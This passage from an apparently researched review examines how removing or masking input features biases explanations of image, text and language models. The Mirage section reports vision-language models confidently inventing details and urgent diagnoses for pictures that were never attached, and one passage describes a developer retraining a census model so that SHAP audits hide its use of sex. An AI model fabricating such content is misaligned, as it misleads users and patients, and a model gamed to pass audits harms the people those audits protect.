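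The mask's shape can also reveal what the object is. *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover* (2024) describes a network trained to restore partly covered objects of one class. Given a car-shaped hole in a picture that had never contained a car, it painted car-like features. An ordinary inpainter is less likely to do this, but the result shows that inpainting can turn the outline's information into visible content. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues more generally that a perfect inpainter would hide the mask but add extra information about the class. The fill that Rong and colleagues use averages neighbouring pixels, so it can't create a new feature such as a snout.

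### Telling a diffusion model what to paint

One way around the problem is to specify what replaces the hidden content. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, test attributions with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a written description. For each photograph, they hide the 10% to 50% of patches that an attribution ranks highest and use the model to fill them with features of the classifier's second most likely class. If the classifier's first choice for a dog photograph is "beagle" and its second is "basset", the model paints features of a basset. The attribution scores points only if the prediction changes to "basset", not to another class such as "jigsaw puzzle".

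The score also depends on where the evidence for the new class lies. Cohen and colleagues compute a second attribution on the repainted picture and measure the share of the top-ranked patches that were repainted or had already supported "basset". This helps avoid crediting a region for a change that came from elsewhere.

Tests that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels often failed to separate real attributions from random ones, while this test separated them clearly. On convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, but the new one favoured GradCAM or FullGrad, two other attribution methods. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its maps are scattered, so removing its top pixels produces stranger images.

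However, the new test may favour compact maps. Stable Diffusion has trouble repainting isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues average the attributions over 16-pixel patches, but a connected region is still easier to turn into part of a basset than scattered patches are. The test also excludes classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw, including many of ImageNet's fine-grained classes. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object to the picture. Even below that limit, a successful change shows that the region can carry evidence for "basset", but not necessarily that the network used it to recognise the beagle.

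Medical researchers also choose what replaces the hidden region. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), they have used inpainting to remove tumours from scans and to replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. They can then compare the original scan with a healthy version of it, which is easier to interpret than a comparison with a version containing the generator's most likely fill.

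### Shapley values and the prediction with nothing visible

Whether a repainted snout is a mistake depends on what removing a feature should mean. Researchers have argued about this mostly in terms of Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings fairly among its players. An explanation of a model's output treats the features as the players and the output as the earnings.

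Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are visible. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the output. The Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. In any single order, the changes lead from the output with nothing visible to the output with everything visible. The Shapley values therefore add up to

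φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − v(∅)

where v(∅) is the prediction with every feature removed. This prediction enters every explanation, so any bias in it does too. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs, the classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. If a dog photograph scores 0.90 when clean and 0.32 when fully blurred, its patches have only 0.58 to share. A fill that lowers the score to 0.001 would leave them 0.899.

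Partly hidden pictures also affect the result, because the formula gives every size of S the same total weight. With 196 patches, half the weight falls on comparisons in which at most half the patches are visible. Running all 2¹⁹⁶ combinations is impossible, so KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, samples some of them and fits a linear formula, much as LIME does but with different weights.

### Two inputs that are always equal

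*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common definitions of v(S). The first replaces hidden features with a fixed value, such as black. The second, independent filling, draws them from other examples in the data, ignoring the visible features. The third, conditional filling, draws them from examples that agree with the visible features, which makes v(S) the ideal output A. The first two are easier to use because they need no model of how the features are related.

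An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice between independent and conditional filling matters. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns the first, so f = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal to each other. Both are equal to 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so each has an average of zero. The investigator wants to explain the prediction for x₁ = x₂ = 1.

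| Visible inputs | v(S), conditional filling | v(S), independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two definitions give different outputs only when x₂ alone is visible. Under conditional filling, x₂ = 1 means that x₁ must also be 1, so the output is 1. Whichever input is revealed first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2, although the model never uses x₂. Independent filling draws x₁ as 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0. The scores are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as expected from the formula f = x₁. But calculating them requires running the model on x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, a pair that never occurs.

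The snout is like x₁, and the rest of the dog's face is like x₂. When the snout is hidden, conditional filling reconstructs it from the rest of the face, which therefore gets some of the credit even if the network relies only on the snout.

### The case for independent filling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with conditional filling, but their software approximated it with independent filling, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is the right definition, and that it is a mistake to try to improve it by making it more conditional.

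One argument against conditional filling is about causes. Features of a real person are related, so someone's height helps predict their weight. But a program's inputs are just numbers, and anyone can enter a height of 190 cm with a weight of 40 kg. To find out what one input does to the output, the investigator should set it and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Conditional filling changes the other inputs too, so the effect it measures for one input includes theirs.

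Janzing and colleagues also tested both definitions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor recordings. They took the correct score of each feature to be its weight times its distance from the average, and independent filling came much closer to this score. However, independent filling computes exactly that formula for a linear model, so the experiment illustrates their definition but doesn't provide separate evidence for it.

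### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can be arbitrary. This behaviour can change the scores. In the example with two equal inputs, g = 6x₁ − 5x₂ gives the same output as f = x₁ on all real data, because x₁ = x₂. But independent filling gives scores of 6 and −5 for g, compared with 1 and 0 for f. Conditional filling gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both.

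A developer could exploit independent filling to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. With independent filling, the average score for sex dropped to zero. With conditional filling, it stayed about the same, because other inputs still carried information about a person's sex. The zero is correct only in that the new network hardly uses the entry for sex, and it would mislead an auditor checking whether predictions still differed between men and women.

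Another of their experiments shows independent filling directly causing missingness bias. They generated records of 20 readings that were normally all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of the records, the first five readings were near the opposite value, and a detector learned to flag these outliers. A correct explanation should give those five readings the highest scores. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the readings had little noise, and two thirds were wrong when they had the most noise. Conditional filling led to far fewer errors. Independent filling often combined readings near 0 from one record with readings near 1 from another, creating the kind of mismatch the detector had learned to flag.

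Conditional filling requires an estimate of how the hidden features depend on the visible ones, and Frye and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. The first trains a generative model to propose values for the hidden features. The second trains a separate network to predict the original model's average output directly from the visible features. The second method was more accurate on all four datasets they tested and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model, but they had to train a new network for each model they explained. This method avoids running the original model on unrealistic inputs, but the explanation depends on how well the separate network has learned.

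### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Its example for independent filling is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Changing a feature that the bank's model doesn't use won't help. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features under both definitions, and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from independent filling. For a linear model this follows almost directly from the formula, but the result matches what the applicant needs to know. It doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature without changing the others.

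Their example for conditional filling is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a group of related ones and ignore the rest. Conditional filling spread the credit across each group of related genes and found more of the 40. A biologist would prefer that ranking, because the aim is to learn about the disease rather than which gene the Lasso happened to pick.

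The same spreading of credit can be confusing in other settings. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional filling gave some of the credit to it, even though the model had never received it. This helps show whether a model relies indirectly on something its developers left out, but it is a poor guide to fixing the model, which has no body mass index input to change.

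Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or independent filling should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional filling standard and leaves independent filling aside. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends independent filling for debugging and conditional filling for measuring how well features predict an outcome. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both, because conditional filling needs a further model of how features are related and independent filling runs the model on unfamiliar inputs. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of movement, includes both kinds. Its generative fill uses flow matching, a technique closely related to diffusion.

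Chen and colleagues point out that the two definitions agree when the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are. Independent filling would paste pieces of other photographs into the gap, and conditional filling would often restore the snout. Someone testing whether a classifier relies on the snout will usually learn more by choosing a specific replacement, such as a cat's snout, and reporting that choice with the score.

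## Deleted and masked words in text classifiers

BERT, a text transformer that Google released in 2018, first learned to guess words hidden behind a MASK token. To turn it into a classifier, developers then fine-tune it on labelled texts, which normally contain no MASK tokens.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a thought experiment to show what can go wrong. Someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with MASK. Because every input is one word long, every masked input is the same lone MASK token, and each word gets the score

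f(word) − f(MASK)

The model learns what to output for each word from the dictionary, which has no entry for MASK. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive. If one training run leaves f(MASK) at 0.50 and another leaves it at 0.90, the word scores 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second. The two models could give the same output for every word in the dictionary and still produce different explanations. If half the words are positive, the ideal output A is about 0.5, but ordinary training doesn't move f(MASK) towards it.

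Hooker and colleagues had objected to masked inputs because accuracy could fall either from lost information or because the model was not trained on such inputs. Hase and colleagues think a stronger argument against masking is needed when the aim is to explain one trained model. Replacing the word did lower that model's confidence, and a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model.

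Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the score also depends on the random seed and the model's prior. The seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The prior is the set of tendencies the model has from its design and training settings rather than from data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect.

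The thought experiment is extreme because some words usually remain visible in real texts. BERT was also trained on inputs containing MASK, but only to predict the hidden words, not to classify sentiment.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words. The table shows how each one removes "not" from "the film was not good".

| Method | What the model processes |
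|---|---|
| Attention mask | "the film was good", with "good" still marked as the fifth word |
| Slicing out | "the film was good", with "good" now the fourth word |
| MASK token | "the film was MASK good" |
| Zero vector | The original sentence, with zeros in place of the numbers that represent "not" |
| Marginalising | Several full sentences, such as "the film was very good", whose predictions it averages |

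The attention mask sets the attention weights on removed tokens to zero, which is the text equivalent of dropping image-patch tokens. Slicing words out also closes the gap they leave in the text. Marginalising is a form of conditional filling in which BERT itself proposes the missing words.

To compare the methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on two datasets, each copy with a different seed. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens with each method, so differences in accuracy should come from how each method represents the missing tokens.

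The attention mask and the MASK token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, it led by up to 2.42 points with BERT and 4.72 with RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the MASK token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

The result for marginalising is less reliable than the others. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random selections of tokens from each text. They used only one selection for marginalising because it takes much longer to compute. When 80% of the tokens are missing, one selection contains a fifth of the text, while ten together cover about 89% on average (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Lost content therefore probably explains some of marginalising's deficit.

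### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues recommend training with masks, a method they call counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random.

Masked texts can keep their original labels, even though "MASK good" could come from a negative review that said "not good". The training data also includes "MASK good" from positive reviews, so the model should learn how often each label goes with the visible words. If its predictions on complete texts are also well calibrated, this brings its output on masked texts close to A. Slicing words out is a harder case, because a shortened text can look just like a complete one, and the model then has to give the same answer to both.

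Counterfactual training raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Hase and colleagues excluded marginalisation from this test because it required too much computation. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Counterfactual training lets an investigator explain the model that people will use, provided that the developers trained it this way from the start, whereas ROAR trains new models only for the test.

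However, explanations often scored worse after this training. Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency, which is how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls when only the selected words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, which is how far it falls when those words are removed (higher is better). One of their explanation methods tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. With counterfactual training, its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 points, and its comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

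Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models' better explanation scores are misleading. An ordinary model's confidence is erratic on unfamiliar fragments, so a search through many fragments can easily find some that push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. Counterfactual training removes many of these extreme responses, which lowers the explanation scores they had inflated.

Counterfactual training can't eliminate the problem, because it removes words at random, while explanation methods choose which words to remove. Hase and colleagues tried training on real explanations during the last pass through the training data. This took a lot of computation, and the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which suggests that training on real explanations made models less robust to missing words than training on random removals did.

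### Questions cut down to one word

The sufficiency of −1.5 on SNLI means that the ordinary BERT models were, on average, slightly more confident when they saw only the selected fragments than when they saw the full text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues had found a more striking version of this in older models by repeatedly deleting the word that seemed least important for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same (*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, 2018).

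In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, shortening inputs this way left 2.27 words of each question in this reading task, 1.50 words of the second sentence in SNLI and 2.30 words of questions about pictures.

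Crowd workers could not do the same on the reading task, where they scored 81 out of 100 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. When Feng and colleagues showed workers a reduced question next to a random selection of words from the full question, the workers preferred the reduced version only about half the time.

Here predictions stay the same even though the question has become meaningless, whereas missing patches made ResNet-50 change predictions that should have stayed the same. Suppose that plausible questions containing "did" would give Tesla's answer an average confidence of 0.10. Losing the other words would then lower the confidence by 0.68, but the way the model handles the fragment would raise it by 0.81. The investigator would see only the net rise of 0.13 and conclude that the deleted words counted slightly against the answer.

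Alternatively, the model may hardly use the question and pick the phrase in the paragraph that looks most like an answer. The average would then be close to 0.78, and deletion would correctly show that the question matters little. Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches them to be unsure about meaningless text. They searched for fragments that preserve the prediction, so their results don't measure how often a random deletion would preserve it.

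To reduce the problem, they fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

Here x is a full text with the correct answer y, x̃ is a reduced text, H is the entropy of the model's output probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards correct answers to full texts, and the second rewards uncertainty about reduced ones. Accuracy barely changed, but the average length of the reduced questions in the reading task rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words.

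Counterfactual training teaches the model to predict the labels that usually go with a fragment, while the entropy term pushes it towards equal probabilities for all answers. If 80% of texts have the same label, a model given no useful input should assign that label a probability of 0.8, so the entropy term would make it too uncertain.

### Deleting "not" from "not good"

Deleting a word seems less disruptive than painting over pixels, because the result is often normal text. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A sentiment classifier should change its prediction in this case, so the change is not a sign of missingness bias.

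Fluent text can still represent a missing word badly. When "not" is deleted from "the film was not good", the classifier treats "the film was good" as a complete sentence, whereas A is an average over everything that could have stood before "good", including "very" and "not". Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.05 for the original sentence and 0.95 for the shortened one, and A is 0.80. Losing "not" then accounts for 0.75 of the rise, and treating the gap as if no word had been there accounts for the other 0.15. The full 0.90 is the right answer for an investigator who wants to know how much the classifier's output would change if the reviewer had left the word out.

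*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that deleting single words does little harm. Deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with annotated explanations) and 1.1 on long reading passages. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points.

Accuracy can miss distortions that matter to an attribution method, though. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890. The prediction is still "positive", so accuracy is unaffected, but the comma gets an attribution score of 0.089.

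### Averaging over likely words

Kim and colleagues use marginalising to avoid such scores. They hide one word, ask BERT how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap, and compute

p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with w in place of word i) × p(w | x without word i)

The sum covers candidate words w with a probability of at least 0.00001. If BERT's probabilities were exactly right, the result would be A for one missing word. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the classifier's output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

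When Kim and colleagues used marginalisation, neutral words received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when they replaced words with the padding token. Marginalisation also did better in a deletion test on 700 film-review sentences, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for the padding token and 0.517 for BERT's unknown-word token.

This conflicts with Hase and colleagues' poor result for marginalising, but the two experiments differ. Kim and colleagues removed one word at a time to compute the scores and at most 20% of the words in the test, because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the text disappears. Hase and colleagues removed up to 80%, and gave marginalising only one selection of tokens per text. They also measured the model's accuracy on incomplete texts rather than the quality of explanations.

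The deletion test also favoured marginalising, because the test replaced words with BERT's guesses instead of deleting them. Pham and colleagues repeated the test, in which lower scores are better, and added a simple alternative to marginalising that deletes each word and records the change in the prediction.

| Dataset and test | Marginalising | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
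| Film reviews, test uses BERT's guesses | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's guesses | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method does best when the test removes words the same way the method does. In other tests, including ROAR and a comparison with words that people had marked as important, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that marginalising was better than deletion.

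Pham and colleagues also found that marginalising can restore the hidden word, much as an inpainter can restore a dog's snout. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when the word is hidden, so "hot" gets an attribution score close to zero. The score stayed near zero even after they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer.

Filling gaps with BERT may be more useful when many words are missing. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's masked texts, the explanations scored slightly but consistently better on three versions of ROAR. However, the explanations did not match people's choices of important words any better.

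### Which class the predictions move towards

Hase and colleagues measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the wrong predictions favor one class. Suppose half the reviews in a set are positive, and a classifier's accuracy falls to 50% when most words are hidden. The classifier may be labeling every masked review positive, which would be class skew, or labeling them at random. The method used by Feng and colleagues can't reveal class skew either, because it is designed to keep every prediction the same.

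Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) provide some indirect evidence of missingness bias in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way and then replaced every token in the test texts with MASK, which left only the length of the text as information. The models did worse than always guessing the most common class, so they must have put some masked texts in rarer classes. A rational guesser who couldn't see the words would lean towards the most common class, so this shift is probably due to the MASK tokens.

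Madsen and colleagues corrected this by masking tokens during training. They left half of each training batch complete and hid between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half, choosing a new random share for each text. The models then matched the baseline of always predicting the most common class on fully masked texts, with no loss of accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and it was sometimes unstable on two artificial reading tasks.

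None of these experiments counts the predicted classes directly. Sridhar and colleagues do so for a Llama model that answers medical questions.

### Word removal in large language models

Chatbots are built on models that learn to predict the next token, and most of these models never see a MASK token in training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report that masking made such models produce degenerate outputs. They therefore compared two other methods, deleting words and replacing them with words from other texts. Replacement keeps the text the same length.

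In one study, researchers tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size and counted how many the explanation beat. On e-SNLI, explanations based on the attention weights of Llama 3.2 beat 86.4% of the random selections when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was about 77% with both methods.

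Deletion usually gave higher figures than replacement on short texts, but replacement gave higher figures for most models on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely degrades the input. Their replacement text is also unnatural. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

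When words were deleted, explanations did worse than the random selections in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Most of these cases involved gradient-based explanations, which often ranked function words such as "a" above words such as "gorgeous".

Deleting apparently unimportant words can also harm a model's performance. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered accuracy, especially on a test with facts hidden in long passages. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing "the" had almost no effect, while removing "a" made answers worse. It tentatively suggests that models use such tokens to store intermediate results. If so, deleting a word can remove some of the model's working space as well as the word's meaning, even when no fill value replaces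 it.

In other cases, removing important text hardly affects models' accuracy. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied yes/no questions about cause and effect that a program had generated from templates. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although formal causal reasoning cannot answer the questions without this information. Yet on one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0%.

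Clarke and colleagues think the models have learned patterns in the templates, probably from copies of the questions in their training data. In many questions, for example, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to find the answer. If so, the small drop correctly reflects what the models use and has little to do with missingness bias. The "hard-working" result is more ambiguous, because the deleted word may have been part of a learned pattern or the altered wording may have confused the models.

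*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that removing words is an unreliable way to test explanations of large language models. A model may give the same answer using knowledge from training, even if it would normally have used the deleted words. It may also refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural. Deletion tests count a refusal as a changed prediction, although it provides little information about how the model reached its original answer.

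Researchers have also begun to use word removal to train models to explain their predictions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes finding the word whose removal most affects a prediction and training the model to give that word as its reason. If the effect comes partly from how the model reacts to the gap, the explanations it learns to give will partly reflect that reaction.

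## Prompts without content and questions without an image

The lone MASK token in Hase and colleagues' thought experiment left BERT with no text to classify. Users of large language models create the same situation when they set a task but leave out the item to be judged, or ask about a picture they didn't attach. The missing item can't influence the answer, so any preference for one answer must come from the rest of the prompt, the model's training or whatever replaces the item.

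### Labelled examples followed by "N/A"

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) can classify texts without further training. The user writes a few labelled examples followed by a new text, and the model computes how likely each label is to come next. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the new text with "N/A" in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). One of their prompts had two examples, "Subpar acting" labelled negative and "Beautiful film" labelled positive. Since "N/A" contains nothing to judge, the two labels should be equally likely, but GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

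Zhao and colleagues name three causes. GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent among the examples (majority label bias) and labels that come near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recency bias can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews and one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. GPT-3 also favours words that were common in its training text (common token bias). When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

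These preferences also affect real reviews, so they are not missingness bias. Swapping the order of two examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%. Zhao and colleagues use the empty item to measure the preferences, since only the preferences remain when there is no review to judge. Missingness bias arises if the text "N/A" adds a preference of its own.

### Dividing by the answer to an empty item

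Their correction is called contextual calibration. Write p(y) for the probability of label y on a real item and p₀(y) for its probability on the empty one. The method computes

score(y) = p(y) / p₀(y)

and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. The general formula in the paper rescales with a softmax instead, which gives 0.38 and 0.62, but the prediction depends only on which score is higher.

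With two labels, this amounts to moving the threshold, so a review counts as positive only if its probability of being positive is above 0.7 rather than 0.5. The best threshold for actual reviews was also above 0.5 with one of the prompts. It was 0.68, and would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

The correction assumes that an empty item should get equal probabilities for all labels. This is the wrong target when one label is more common than the others, as with the entropy term that Feng and colleagues used, but it matters little on balanced datasets. MCal, by Sridhar and colleagues, also corrects a model's outputs without changing the model itself.

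In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged p₀ over three empty items: "N/A", the MASK placeholder and an empty string. With four examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. The paper's summary gives 30 points as the largest gain, but its results include a bigger one, from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14 topics with no examples. Gains were small where GPT-3 was already accurate, as on film reviews with four examples, where accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. In a few tests, accuracy fell slightly.

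### "N/A" is also a text

One objection to treating "N/A" as an empty input is that it means something, so the model may respond to it as it would to any other text. Zhao and colleagues' comparison supports this. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the empty input was the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. All three inputs improved accuracy, but they should have helped about equally if none of them had any content.

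*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that calibrating GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with "N/A" shifted its predictions slightly further towards "positive" on three sets of reviews, and that a longer string of "N/A"s made this worse. Dividing by p₀ raises any label whose p₀ is too low, so GPT-J must rate "N/A" as more negative than the prompt alone would warrant. Suppose the prompt pushes ordinary reviews to 0.6 for positive. If "N/A" gets 0.5, the correction leaves the push in place, and if it gets 0.4, the correction adds to it. The correction therefore carries the placeholder's missingness bias over to every real item.

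Random English words did not have this effect on reviews, but they did not reveal another source of bias. Fei and colleagues used GPT-J to label tweets "neutral" or "hate". Random English words led the model to favour neither label, but random words from the tweets themselves led it to give "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly equally common. The researchers call this effect of a subject's vocabulary domain-label bias. They measure it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label probabilities, which is about 0.45 here.

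Their method therefore builds its empty items from the texts to be classified. It draws random words from these texts until it has a string as long as the average text, then records the model's label probabilities for that string. It repeats this 20 times and averages the results. It then divides the label probabilities for each real text by this average, as contextual calibration does. The method needs no labels, and about 50 texts are enough to draw the words from.

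Over 24 datasets, this raised the average macro-F1, a score that weights every class equally, by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The difference from calibration with "N/A" was largest on three tweet datasets. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 51.5 uncorrected, 36.2 after calibration with "N/A" and 61.4 after calibration with words from the tweets.

Random words from the dataset also carry content. If 95% of the tweets were hateful, a probability of 0.95 for "hate" would be a sensible guess, and dividing by it would discard useful information. The method works on this dataset because the model's lean towards "hate" does not match the actual share of hateful tweets.

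### Do the corrections still matter?

Among GPT-3 versions with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the larger ones did no better on datasets with strong domain-label bias unless Fei and colleagues corrected their outputs. Training a model to follow instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. On the tweet datasets, with an instruction in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 64.1 uncorrected, 56.7 when corrected with "N/A" and 68.1 when corrected with random words from the tweets. *Beyond Performance* (2024) applied both corrections to the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and compared the corrections with fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples.

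All these models came out before 2024, so the experiments don't show how much "N/A" would shift the predictions of models from 2025 and 2026, or whether dividing by its probabilities would improve them. The method also fits newer models less well. It needs a probability for each label, and when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that probability depends on the particular reasoning it wrote.

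### Descriptions of pictures that nobody attached

There is much more recent evidence on missing images. A vision-language model combines a language model with a network that turns images into tokens, so it can run on a question alone. Leaving out the image is the same as dropping all the image tokens.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models confidently described the non-existent picture more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any uncertainty. The paper calls these descriptions mirages. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing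 microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The prompt's wording had a large effect. When the prompt instructed them to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The companies' own chat applications mentioned the missing picture more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

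To test whether the invented findings were biased, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide or photograph of a mole, 200 times each. Gemini named a disease much more often than it answered "normal" or refused. Its most frequent diagnoses included heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas, which all need urgent attention. The prompt described an image as attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which favoured naming a disease. When asked whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 reported that the X-ray was normal.

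Models can also lean towards disease when they are given an image. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of 15,408 outputs from six models, five of the six invented findings when shown a real X-ray of a healthy chest. They over-reported common findings and under-reported rare ones. A model that invents pneumonia without an X-ray may therefore be showing a tendency that it also has when given one.

### Right answers without the picture

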